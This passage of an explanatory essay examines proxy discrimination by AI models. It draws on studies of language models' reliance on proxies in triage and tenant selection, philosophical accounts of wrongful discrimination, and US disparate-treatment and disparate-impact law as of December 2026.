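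With 80 examples and useless proxies, the models made errors in 30% to 38% of pairs, compared with the learner's 2%. Anyone comparing these error rates could tell that something was badly wrong, but not whether the models were misusing the proxies or misjudging the task fields.

### How far the result reaches

The patients are simulated because an exact reference requires knowing the true formula for risk, and nobody knows it for real patients. In the simulation, risk is a weighted sum of the fields, so linear regression is an excellent learner. With real patients, a learner that allowed fields to interact, or had strong medical assumptions built in, could support a different level of reliance given the same examples.

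The size of the problem also depends on the structure of the data. With 18 fields, 80 examples and heavily overlapping task fields, Sonnet's excess reliance disappeared, while the other three models still showed effects of 12 to 16 points. In the main comparison, three of the four models had to answer immediately with a patient number. Step-by-step reasoning might help, and an AI agent that could run its own regression on the 80 examples might match the learner, but Wu and Xiao tested neither.

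In other tests with a known answer, models adjusted to evidence, but often by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models a series of coin flips and compared their predictions with the correct Bayesian estimate. The smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones often became too confident. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), the ideal reasoner found the right rule every time after five examples, while the models levelled off at about 62%. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that those which recognised the same cue could rely on it very differently, so noticing a piece of evidence does not ensure that a model gives it the right weight.

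*Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human judges, too, systematically give cues more or less weight than their predictive value warrants. Wu and Xiao didn't give their task to doctors or nurses, so their results can't show whether replacing a person with a model would make reliance on proxies better or worse.

For some questions, public statistics can provide a rough reference without a simulation. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 patient descriptions written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with US figures for 18 diseases. For 14 of the diseases, o3-mini misrepresented the share of at least one racial group by more than 20%, most often by including too many Black patients. But this comparison measures what a model associates with a disease, and a triage decision might depend heavily on that association or not at all.

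Even an accurate association may be irrelevant to the decision. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models treated younger women's symptoms as less urgent than the same symptoms in men. They appeared to diagnose the women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age. At 65, when the condition is much rarer, the gap disappeared. The patient's sex was real evidence about the likely diagnosis, but these symptoms needed emergency assessment in either sex. How much reliance on a proxy is warranted always depends on the outcome chosen, so Wu and Xiao say that their reference cannot settle whether using a proxy is lawful or morally justified.

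## When a stand-in departs from the request, and when it wrongs the person judged

A system that gives a proxy exactly the weight the evidence supports can still fail the user, who meant something else, or wrong the person judged, who had no say in the request. Either can happen without the other. If a retired couple ask for a state with happy people and get a list of rich states, they may end up somewhere that doesn't suit them, but nobody else has lost anything. If a landlord asks for reliable tenants and gets a shortlist with hardly anyone from a minority group, the landlord may be pleased with it, but the rejected applicants have a serious complaint.

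### What the user would have accepted

Whether a stand-in is faithful to a request depends on whether the user would accept it if they saw it, whether a more direct measure was available, and whether it brings in something the user had ruled out. In one easy case, Gemini 2.0 Flash apparently treated a freelancer's low rate as a sign of inexperience. No client would want that guess when the profile already stated the freelancer's experience.

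Acceptance is harder to judge, because it depends on how much the user sees. The letting agent whose system shortlists everyone in the North zone might not object if told only that the system "considered location". The agent might object on learning that the shortlist leaves out 240 members of group B with stable incomes, all of whom would have paid on time. But if nothing else in the file predicted late payment as well as zone did, the agent might accept zone after all. A fair test would have to show the user the stand-in, its main effects and the best alternative. Hardly anyone who types a four-word request will read all that, so a designer who applies the test is guessing what a better-informed user would say.

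"Available" is also vague. It could describe a fact in the file, one the agent could get by phoning a previous landlord, or one that would take six months of bank statements to establish. And whether one measure is more direct than another depends on the aim. Counting chronic conditions is a better guide than predicted spending for a hospital manager who wants to help the sickest patients, but not for one who wants to cut next year's bills. If the manager asks only for "high-risk patients", the system can't tell from the request which aim they have.

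The agent in the tenant example had removed group membership from the data. The agent may have only wanted the field gone, in which case using zone is consistent with the request. But the agent may also have wanted group to have no influence on the shortlist, and using zone brings that influence back. The data file looks the same either way, but an explicit instruction can make clear which was meant. If an employer had written the instructions against discrimination that Karvonen and Marks used, the models that still favoured Black candidates would have departed from the request.

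Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* describes a philosophy hiring committee that anonymises applications so that gender can't affect its decisions. The committee then relies on features that seem objective, such as how much each candidate has published. Johnson cites an estimate that women write 14% to 16% of published philosophy papers, although they make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty. Judging candidates by publication rate will therefore tend to put women at a disadvantage.

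The committee would probably keep the criterion even after seeing those figures, since publishing is part of what academics usually mean by a good candidate. But the criterion partly restores what anonymising was supposed to remove, and Johnson doubts that any alternative would avoid similar problems. The committee seems to want two conflicting things, and no stand-in can satisfy both.

### The same words from different users

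Suppose three landlords each ask for "tenants who will suit the building". The first hasn't thought much about it and would be happy with quiet people who pay on time. The second wants to keep out group B but deliberately leaves that out of the request. The third runs a block for retired people and means older tenants.

The three tests work as well as they ever do when the landlord is merely vague. But when the landlord uses coded language to exclude group B, a shortlist without group B counts as faithful, because it is what the landlord wants and the request rules nothing out. A system that took the words literally and ranked applicants by payment record would treat them better by departing from the landlord's intent, so fidelity to the user can't be the only standard for a system that judges other people.

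The landlord with the retirement block has the opposite problem. A system that avoids age because it is a protected attribute will recommend thirty-year-olds, who don't fit the request. Protected attributes can also be relevant when someone is looking for a home. A woman who wants "a good area" for her Korean-speaking mother may mean one with Korean shops and a doctor who speaks the language. If so, recommending places with many Korean residents fits her request, and her preference turns nobody away because she is choosing for her own family. But the system would be wrong to assume that every user with a Korean name has the same preference.

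A system can rarely tell from one message which kind of user sent it. Asking whether the user accepts the stand-in may not help, because people use coded language so that they can deny what they meant. A landlord who wanted to exclude group B might protest loudly if the system described the shortlist as excluding that group.

Offering the landlord a more direct measure reveals more about the motive for using zone. A landlord who only wants punctual payers should be glad to switch to income stability, which predicts punctual payment better, while one who uses zone to exclude group B has a reason to refuse. Refusal isn't proof, since some landlords will distrust the income data or prefer what they know. But an applicant who could show that a landlord had refused the better measure several times, with a new excuse each time, would have a reasonable case that the landlord was discriminating.

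A system that adapts to its user's corrections could learn the code without anyone explaining it. If the landlord keeps discarding shortlisted applicants from group B, the system will rank such applicants lower, using whatever inputs identify them.

Rivera's recruiters are hard to place in any of these categories. Many of them seem to have been sincere about "fit", but their idea of it already included the hobbies of their own social class. If told that their measure favoured people who rowed or played squash, some would probably have agreed that this was what they meant. A proxy for class would then pass the acceptance test, even though nobody had set out to exclude anyone.

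People on both sides of US politics suspect vague words of being code. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) quotes a memorandum that Attorney General Pam Bondi issued in July 2025. The memorandum gives "cultural competence" and "lived experience" as examples of neutral-sounding criteria that can be unlawful proxies if an organisation adopts them to favour or disfavour people with a protected characteristic. Critics of "culture fit" make the same accusation against different employers. In both cases, it's impossible to tell from the words alone who is right.

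### Which definitions catch the tenant shortlist

The rejected applicants may not care what the agent meant, because their complaint is about how the system treated them. Whether that treatment counts as proxy discrimination depends on the definition. Tschantz found that existing definitions are based on statistical dependence, causal effects or intentions, and often on a combination of these.

The tenant example shows how much the choice matters. If the shortlist were everyone with a stable income instead of everyone in the North, it would include 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and nobody on it would pay late.

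| What a definition may require | Shortlist by zone | Shortlist by stable income |
|---|---|---|
| The input correlates with group | Yes | Yes, but less strongly |
| Group is a cause of the input | Depends on why the groups live apart | Depends on why their incomes differ |
| Changing the input changes the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Using the input makes the shortlist unbalanced | Yes: 80% of A, 20% of B | Yes: 80% of A, 60% of B |
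| The input is useful because it correlates with group | Yes | No |
| The agent chose the input to exclude group B | No | No |

Correlation is the weakest requirement, because almost any interesting fact about people correlates at least slightly with race. Datta and colleagues, one of the research teams in Tschantz's survey, narrowed it by requiring the proxy and the protected attribute to predict each other. A gym's men's and women's locker rooms pass this test, since someone's sex and the room they use predict each other. An individual locker fails, because knowing someone's sex doesn't reveal which locker they have. This seems odd if the worry is that a system could work out someone's sex, since the locker does reveal that. In the tenant example, zone and group each predict the other correctly 80% of the time, so zone fails the strict version of the test but could count as a proxy under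 a version that allows for degrees.

Kilbertus and colleagues defined a proxy as something that the protected attribute affects and that "we choose to label as a proxy". Weerts and colleagues point out that this could imply a distinction between effects that are wrong to act on and effects that are harmless. If so, the definition assumes a moral judgement without arguing for it. The causal requirement can also exclude obvious proxies. Tschantz describes an employer who tries to avoid staff with high healthcare costs by looking for people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other.

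Definitions based on a causal effect on the decision can also give different answers. Suppose a system takes one point off for living in the South, but living there also tends to give tenants a longer record with a single landlord, which adds one point. If these effects cancel out, moving to the South makes no difference overall. The system still uses zone under definitions that consider the effect of changing that field alone, but not under a definition based on the total effect. In the simple tenant example, nothing cancels out, so both kinds of definition give the same answer.

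Tschantz suggests checking whether an input is responsible for an imbalance by running the system on many sets of data, with and without the input, and comparing the results. If zone were the only field in the agent's file, removing it would leave the agent to pick 500 people at random, and the groups would do about equally well, so zone would be responsible for the imbalance. But income stability would also count as responsible under this check.

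Only Prince and Schwarcz's definition, which is based on why an input is useful, separates the two shortlists. The shortlist that uses zone meets their definition, but the one that uses income stability doesn't. Neither shortlist meets a definition that requires intent, and both meet one based only on the imbalance. Tschantz doesn't choose among the definitions. He thinks the term "proxy discrimination" becomes more apt as more of these conditions hold, and warns that a precise definition would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification.

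### Does it matter what the agent knew?

Most people agree that using a proxy to harm a group out of hostility is wrong. They disagree about whether it is wrong to use one for an acceptable purpose without intending or even noticing the effect on the group.

One argument, about outcomes, is that if the shortlist is close to the one the agent would have made using the protected attribute, the rejected applicants are no better off because the agent avoided using it. Another, about process, is that nobody should be free to do indirectly what they may not do directly. Both arguments get stronger as a system gains more inputs, because its predictions get closer to those it would have made with the protected attribute.

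Tschantz contrasts these with the view of Alexander and Cole, two legal scholars who were more reluctant to condemn hidden proxies. In their account, the law forbids even rational uses of race because a blanket ban also catches irrational ones, and because open use of race reinforces negative attitudes. But a hidden proxy can be rational, and they think it can't reinforce those attitudes if people don't know about it.

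Alexander and Cole imagine a School E, which doesn't realise that its admissions rule works because the rule correlates with race. They think this ignorance makes the school innocent. But once School E finds out why the rule works, it seems to be in the same moral position as School C, which knew about the correlation when it adopted a similar rule. Alexander and Cole admit they are uncomfortable with rewarding ignorance.

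Their view implies that a letting agent who never checks why zone predicts late payment is innocent, while one who commissions an audit becomes responsible for what it finds. This gives agents a reason not to check. It also makes the wrong depend on the agent's state of mind, even though the effect on applicants is the same.

### What might make proxy use wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination quotes the philosopher Eidelson, who in 2015 called it "something of a philosophical embarrassment" that so little work had explored the idea of wrongful discrimination. The entry adds that the field has since matured. Philosophers still disagree, and the main accounts imply different conclusions about the tenant shortlist.

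Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, argued roughly that some discrimination is wrong because it expresses a false and disrespectful belief that certain people have lower moral status. Someone can use a proxy without holding any such belief. An inaccurate proxy is morally troubling because it places unnecessary burdens on society. On these premises, it is hard to object to the agent's use of zone, which does predict late payment, unless the agent could have avoided those burdens by using something better.

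Alexander later abandoned this position. *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (Alexander, 2016) reviews the explanations in the literature, including Alexander's own, and finds none convincing. It concludes that if discrimination is sometimes wrong, "we still don't know why it is". This is a minority position, but it is a useful warning against treating any single theory as the test a system has to pass.

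Hellman thinks people disagree about proxies partly because they use the word in two senses. In the descriptive sense, a proxy is connected with a protected trait in one of several ways. In the normative sense, calling something a proxy means that people should treat using it as using the protected trait itself. Using it isn't automatically wrong, but the decision-maker needs a much stronger justification.

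Hellman argues that the normative sense of "proxy" depends on the practice in which people use the word. In a club that allows proxy voting, Sarah can appoint Paul to vote for her. Suppose the rules instead let the president choose who votes for Sarah, and she has no say in how that person votes. That person would be her proxy under the rules, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of voting, which on Hellman's view is to let Sarah exercise her autonomy. Similarly, deciding what should count as a proxy for race requires a view about what discrimination is and why race deserves protection.

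Philosophers disagree about what discrimination is. On the reasons view, someone discriminates by race only if they treat race as a reason for their decision. On the causes view, it is enough that race affected the decision. In Hellman's example, Jack sincerely rejects race as a factor but unconsciously sees a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified, and hires Jane instead. Jack discriminates on the causes view but not on the reasons view. If the reasons view is correct, a machine-learning system will almost never use proxies in the normative sense unless a person tells it to, because it has no reasons of its own. Hellman leaves open whether some algorithms do something close enough to acting for a reason.

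Hellman's own account combines the causes view with the premise that race and sex deserve protection because treating people differently on these grounds is more likely to demean them. An input is a normative proxy if a protected trait causally contributes to the decision through it, and if using the input expresses much the same thing as using the trait. If a hiring system marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, Hellman counts this as using a proxy for sex, because excluding Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. But if a university favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college, she doesn't count this as using a proxy for race, even if the aim is to admit more Black and Latino students. Using zip codes in lending is a closer case, but Hellman thinks it plausibly counts because many people associate it with a history of racial exclusion.

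In the tenant example, whether the exclusion is demeaning on this account depends on what "the South" means to people in that city. If everyone knows it as the place where group B lives, excluding its residents may well be demeaning. But the agent could get just as unbalanced a shortlist by using supermarket instead of zone, and people would probably find that bizarre, not demeaning. A model that combines 300 inputs may have no public meaning. Hellman's account therefore seems weakest where machine learning is most opaque, unless excluding so many members of one group is demeaning however the system does it. She says she doesn't defend the premises in this paper.

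Johnson (2024) argues in *The Hard Proxy Problem* that an algorithm uses a feature as a proxy for a group if a history of discrimination against the group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. On this view, the programmer's intentions don't matter, and correlation between the feature and the group isn't enough. As Hellman explains, the theory doesn't even require the feature to correlate with the group today.

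Two cities could both have exactly the figures in the tenant example. In the first, landlords in the North refused members of group B for decades. In the second, nobody ever refused them, but people moved occasionally and preferred not to be in a small local minority. Simple models of housing choice show that preferences this mild can lead to strong segregation. On Johnson's account, zone is a proxy for group only in the first city. That difference seems morally important, but no test that uses only the agent's data could detect it. It may also matter little to an applicant in the second city, who loses the flat for the same statistical reason.

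Hellman uses two cases to argue that no existing definition of a proxy covers every case. In the first, a bank's algorithm has no information about race but uses zip code to predict who will repay a loan, and it excludes many Black and Latino borrowers. The second adapts Prince and Schwarcz's example of the life insurer and involves a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. The intentional account explains neither case. The historical account explains the bank case but probably not the insurance case, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

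Hellman argues that Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers only the insurance case, because zip code would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. This conclusion seems premature, because the definition requires only part of a proxy's usefulness to come from its effect on the group. If race adds anything to what zip code reveals about wealth and income, the definition could cover the bank case as well.

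Hellman also questions Johnson's method of treating the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a sign that a real proxy is involved. Hellman argues that this feeling may reflect a judgement about how people ought to treat the feature, in which case Johnson's theory describes a normative relationship after all.

### If every judgement uses proxies

Any landlord has to judge reliability by a proxy, and Johnson thinks the same is true of nearly all reasoning from evidence. A program that recognises dogs, for example, uses pixel values as a proxy for shape and shape as a proxy for being a dog. A defender of the agent might therefore say that an accurate proxy can't wrong anybody, and that the rejected applicants are just unlucky, like people who lose out to any other imperfect test.

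This argument has some merit, because selecting by income stability would turn away 300 people, half of whom would have paid on time. If rejecting reliable applicants were enough to wrong them, using the best measure in the example would wrong people too.

One reply is that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. The members of group B with stable incomes have done nothing to suggest that they will pay late, and zone counts against them only because of what other people in their group tend to do. But all evidence about a person relies on what similar people tend to do. Even a record of late payments predicts future lateness only because people with such records often pay late again. So treating people as individuals can't mean never generalising. It might mean using the relevant facts about a person that are reasonably easy to get, but then the claim is about better measures.

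This reply also doesn't explain what is special about group B. The zone shortlist rejects 100 members of group A who live in the South, even though only 10% of them would pay late, compared with 12% of the people on the shortlist. They are rejected because so many of their neighbours belong to group B. If the wrong is failing to treat people as individuals, the agent wrongs these members of group A as much as it wrongs members of group B, although most people who object to the shortlist are probably not thinking of them.

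A second reply appeals to past injustice. Suppose members of group B live in the South because landlords once refused them elsewhere. The agent compounds that injustice by treating its result as a reason to deny them another home. The prediction's accuracy is no defence, since the earlier wrong may be what makes it accurate. This reply fits with structural theories of racism, which *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) applies to proxy discrimination. These theories cover how unequal power keeps a group subordinate, as well as individual choices and bad intentions.

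But if employers' discrimination is also why members of group B more often have unstable incomes, selecting by income compounds an injustice too. The reply then counts against the agent's best measure as well as its worst, even though the agent may have had no part in either injustice. The reply is more plausible as one consideration among several than as a ban. It also doesn't cover people with a genetic disease, whose disadvantage may not come from anyone's wrongdoing.

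According to the reply from better measures, a proxy wrongs people when the decision-maker could reasonably have used something more direct. This is the most persuasive objection to the zone shortlist if income stability is on file, because the agent would lose nothing by using that instead. The reply also explains why a coarse proxy can be acceptable in an emergency but not in a routine decision with a week to spare.

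This account has limits too. A better measure may cost more than a small landlord can afford, or require applicants to hand over bank records they would rather keep private. The account also doesn't explain why protected attributes matter. An agent who ignored good evidence and ranked tenants by the first letter of their surnames would also treat people carelessly, but few would consider this as bad as racial discrimination. Explaining the difference requires something like Hellman's point about demeaning treatment or Johnson's about history.

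Johnson also replies to the agent's defender that the standard of accuracy may itself carry old injustices. A hiring committee that accurately predicts academic success will reproduce whatever biases affect who succeeds. This reply is good when the outcome is as disputed as "a worthwhile candidate", but weaker for the letting agent, who wants the rent on time and has an accurate record of who paid it.

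The insurance case is the hardest for anyone who thinks using an accurate proxy can be wrong. Membership of the support group predicts claims, no permitted measure does better, and the customers' disadvantage may not result from past injustice. If the insurer still wrongs them, it must be because their genes are a reason the insurer shouldn't act on, however good the prediction. One view in the philosophy of discrimination accepts this and holds that each society has to choose which valid reasons to exclude. If that view is right, moral argument alone can't settle which proxies are wrong to use, because the answer depends partly on what the law forbids.

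## How US discrimination law tests a proxy

US discrimination law has no general test for proxies, so someone who thinks they were denied a home or a job because of one has to claim disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment depends on why the decision-maker acted. Disparate impact depends on how a practice affects a group and whether anything justifies it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers renting and buying homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. These laws protect different attributes. For example, the Fair Housing Act lists race, sex and disability but not age, so it may not prohibit a landlord from preferring older applicants unless the preference also excludes families with children.

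### Choosing a proxy on purpose

An accurate generalisation is no defence to disparate treatment. Los Angeles once made women in its water and power department pay 14.84% more than men into the pension fund, because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but held that the higher contributions violated Title VII, which protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid more only because of their sex.

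A neutral-looking criterion can also count as disparate treatment if someone chose it for its link to a group. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension. The pension depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension isn't in itself age discrimination, because age and years of service are different facts. But an employer could be using pension status as a proxy for age if it were to "suppose a correlation between the two factors and act accordingly".

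Knowing that a criterion will hurt a group doesn't by itself prove a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for state jobs when more than 98% of its veterans were men, so the legislators must have known this would hurt women's chances. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about that policy, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its adverse effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

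A landlord who ranks applicants by zone to keep out group B is discriminating intentionally, even if the file doesn't record anyone's group. One who uses zone because it predicts late payment, and regrets the effect on group B, probably isn't. Both would produce the same shortlist, so a court would have to infer the motive from other evidence, such as emails or a refusal to use a better measure.

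### When nobody chose the proxy

None of those cases involved a criterion picked by a machine. Suppose the letting agent asks for reliable tenants, the model ranks applicants by zone, and the agent sees only a list of names. The agent never assumed that zone correlated with group. Perhaps the developer didn't either, and a formula has no purposes. On a strict reading of *Hazen Paper* and *Feeney*, the ranking isn't disparate treatment.

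Other rulings put more weight on what caused the decision. In *Bostock* (2020), the Court said that an employer breaks Title VII if it intentionally relies partly on an employee's sex or, put differently, if changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision. These two versions of the test usually give the same result when a person decides, but a model's decision can change with a candidate's race without anyone having intended it. Courts would then have to decide which version matters.

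The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the federal government on the law, describes Title VII in terms of both motive and cause. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) calls the statute a "motive-based exception" to employers' freedom to dismiss staff. It then reads "because of" as referring to a but-for cause, meaning something without which the decision would have been different.

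The causal reading would help some people more than others. When Samad and colleagues changed only a family's stated race, two models recommended different parts of Chicago, so race made the difference. In the tenant example, applicants from groups A and B with the same address would have received the same answer, so a member of group B would have to argue that they would have lived elsewhere if they had belonged to group A. That is much harder to prove about one person.

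People can also form an intent to discriminate after a model has selected a proxy. If a developer discovers that zone is useful only because it sorts applicants by group, and keeps it for that reason, the case starts to resemble the proxy in *Hazen Paper*. If the developer keeps it despite the effect on group B, *Feeney* weighs against finding intent. The applicant needs to find out what the developer knew.

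An employer may also have trouble defending its use of a system that nobody can explain. In many disparate-treatment cases, a qualified applicant who was rejected can require the employer to give a legitimate reason. Under *Texas v. Burdine* (1981), that reason must be "clear and reasonably specific". "The model gave her a low score" hardly meets that standard if the employer can't say what the score depended on. But the applicant still has to persuade the court that discrimination was the real reason. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, a judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim in 2024 but let disparate-impact claims continue.

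### How *Griggs* removed the need to prove intent

Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, a Duke Power plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in its other departments to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

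The lower courts found that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it had not shown that either the diploma requirement or the tests measured the ability to do the jobs. Employees who met neither requirement were already performing well in the same departments. A company vice-president had testified that the requirements would generally improve the overall quality of the workforce. "Overall quality" is about as vague as "reliable", and Duke Power used the diploma and the tests to measure it. The Court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

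Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules set out a similar sequence for housing.

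### Identifying the practice

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended disparate impact to vague and subjective criteria. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and left the decision to supervisors. All eight justices who took part agreed that employees can bring disparate-impact claims against such decisions. Otherwise, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding a subjective interview to a test. Justice O'Connor wrote that an "undisciplined system of subjective decisionmaking" could have the same effects as intentional discrimination.

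The bank had warned that nobody could validate judgements about qualities such as loyalty, common sense and tact. The justices disagreed about how strict to be. Four thought employers would often find subjective decisions easier to justify than standardised tests. Justice Blackmun, writing for three, cited the American Psychological Association's view that interviews and similar assessments are open to the same scientific scrutiny as written tests. On either view, an employer can't avoid the law by asking for "culture fit" instead of a test score.

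The practice is harder to identify when a model makes the selection. It could be the decision to use the model, the instruction to find reliable tenants, or the use of zone as an input. Naming zone gives the clearest claim, but applicants rarely know which inputs a model used. Title VII helps a little by letting a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of inputs may qualify, but if an expert can remove zone and run the model again, a court may expect the plaintiff to do so.

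A single model can make a group claim easier to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action by women at Walmart over pay and promotion because local managers had used their discretion in different ways. If an employer sends every application through one model with one prompt, applicants can challenge that as a common practice. But if each manager writes a different prompt, the criteria may vary almost as much as they did at Walmart.

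### Measuring the disparity

US agencies have a rough guideline for how large a disparity has to be. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. Agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline comes from employment, so a court in a housing case has no duty to follow it, but the arithmetic is the same. For the shortlist of everyone in the North zone, the ratio is

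20% ÷ 80% = 0.25.

That is far below the threshold. But the shortlist of everyone with a stable income, which is the best measure in the example, also falls short:

60% ÷ 80% = 0.75.

A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, but it doesn't prove discrimination. It can also mislead when numbers are small. If an agent shortlists three of 20 applicants from one group and two of 20 from another, the ratio is 10% ÷ 15%, or about 0.67, but replacing one shortlisted person from the first group with one from the second would reverse the two rates. Courts also consider whether chance could explain a difference, and often look for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations. With 500 applicants in each group, the gap for the zone shortlist is about 19 standard deviations and the gap for the income shortlist is about 7.

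### Showing that the practice caused it

*Inclusive Communities* (2015) confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas non-profit had challenged how a Texas agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The agency approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes for non-elderly people in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The non-profit argued that this kept subsidised housing in minority neighbourhoods.

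The Court allowed the claim in principle but imposed a "robust causality requirement". A plaintiff must point to a policy that causes the disparity, so that defendants aren't held liable for disparities they didn't create. When the case went back to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it hadn't identified such a policy.

A landlord doesn't answer the claim by arguing that zone only reflects where people already live and that landlords didn't segregate the city, even if that's true. Duke Power hadn't created the difference in schooling between Black and white men in North Carolina, but it turned that difference into a difference in jobs. Similarly, the zone rule turns segregation it didn't cause into a disparity in who gets shortlisted, which a random choice would have avoided.

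The causation requirement is harder to meet when applicants can see only the results. If a building has few tenants from group B, the reason could be the model, the rent, the advertising or who applied. An applicant who can't examine the model or its data may be unable to tell these causes apart.

### Why "find reliable tenants" is not a justification

If a model shortlists tenants because they live in the North, the landlord has to justify selecting them by where they live. Saying that the model was looking for reliable tenants describes only the landlord's aim, which is legitimate, and not how the model chose them.

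Duke Power's defence failed for the same reason. Wanting a better workforce didn't show that diplomas measured anything the jobs required. Under the approach in *Griggs*, the landlord would need evidence that late payment is a fair measure of reliability and that zone predicts late payment among applicants like these. The example meets the second requirement, because applicants in the North pay late less often.

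Showing that a field is relevant would justify only part of its influence if the model relies on it far more than the evidence supports, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with patients' insurance. A language model's criteria can also change with the prompt, so a study that validated one prompt would provide little evidence about another.

How much evidence the law requires is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. It rejects guidance that warned employers about criminal record checks that don't accurately predict who will be a "responsible, reliable, or safe employee". Under the Office's standard, zone would probably pass because it has some predictive value.

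That standard is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office lists aptitude tests and high school diplomas among the requirements courts should presume to be job-related, yet those are the two requirements Duke Power failed to justify. One stated purpose of the 1991 Act was also to codify the meaning of business necessity in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* (1989), which had made these cases harder for plaintiffs to win. The Office has some support in *Inclusive Communities*, where the Court said that defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

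### Showing that something better was available

The zone shortlist is most vulnerable at the last step. Suppose the file records income stability, and the agent still wants 500 names. Choosing them at random from the 700 applicants with stable incomes would give about 286 from group A and 214 from group B. None of them would pay late, compared with 60 of the 500 people in the North. The disparity would also shrink, with the ratio between the groups' selection rates rising from 0.25 to 0.75.

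The result is less certain if the agent has to pay for bank records to find out who has a stable income. The Office of Legal Counsel says that an alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and that a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness should defeat the claim. When it quotes Title VII, it adds "equally effective" in square brackets because the statute doesn't contain those words. The statute instead refers to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Four justices had already used a similar standard in *Watson*, but they were not a majority.

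This step could become more important as developers get better at searching for models that are equally accurate but less discriminatory. If a search takes little time or money, an employer will find it harder to argue that no such model was available.

### What the Constitution requires

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) explains why disparate impact claims depend on statutes. Applicants to the Washington, DC, police force had to pass a test of verbal skills that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The plaintiffs argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court held that unequal results alone don't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids purposeful discrimination by government. The Court worried that a broader rule would put many tax, welfare and licensing laws in doubt.

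*Davis* limits what plaintiffs can claim under the Constitution but leaves Congress room to pass disparate-impact laws. The Court said that extending the disparate-impact approach to new areas should be left to legislation. It also accepted that an unequal effect can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose.

The Office of Legal Counsel now makes a different constitutional argument. It says that a law penalising unequal results will push employers to make decisions by race, and that the government can't pressure others to do what it may not do itself. In its view, disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. The Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

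The argument is stronger after *Callais* than it was a few years ago, but the Court hasn't applied that decision to employment. The comparison with voting cases is also imperfect, because a remedy there may involve drawing districts with race in mind, whereas a landlord can replace zone with income stability without considering any applicant's race. *Griggs* is also a problem for the argument, because the company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that the risk of intent was still serious, given the plant's segregated jobs and the date the tests began.

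### Federal policy in December 2026

Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs agencies but can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the order's effects vary by area of law.

| Area | What federal agencies have done | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
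| Federally funded programmes | The Justice Department and others have removed their disparate-impact rules | Claims of intentional discrimination |
| Employment | The Justice Department has called the existing guidelines unconstitutional | Private disparate-impact suits under Title VII |
| Housing | HUD has proposed removing its disparate-impact rules | Private disparate-impact suits under the Fair Housing Act |
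| Credit | The regulator has declared that the credit statute doesn't allow disparate-impact claims | Courts can disagree, and the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages |

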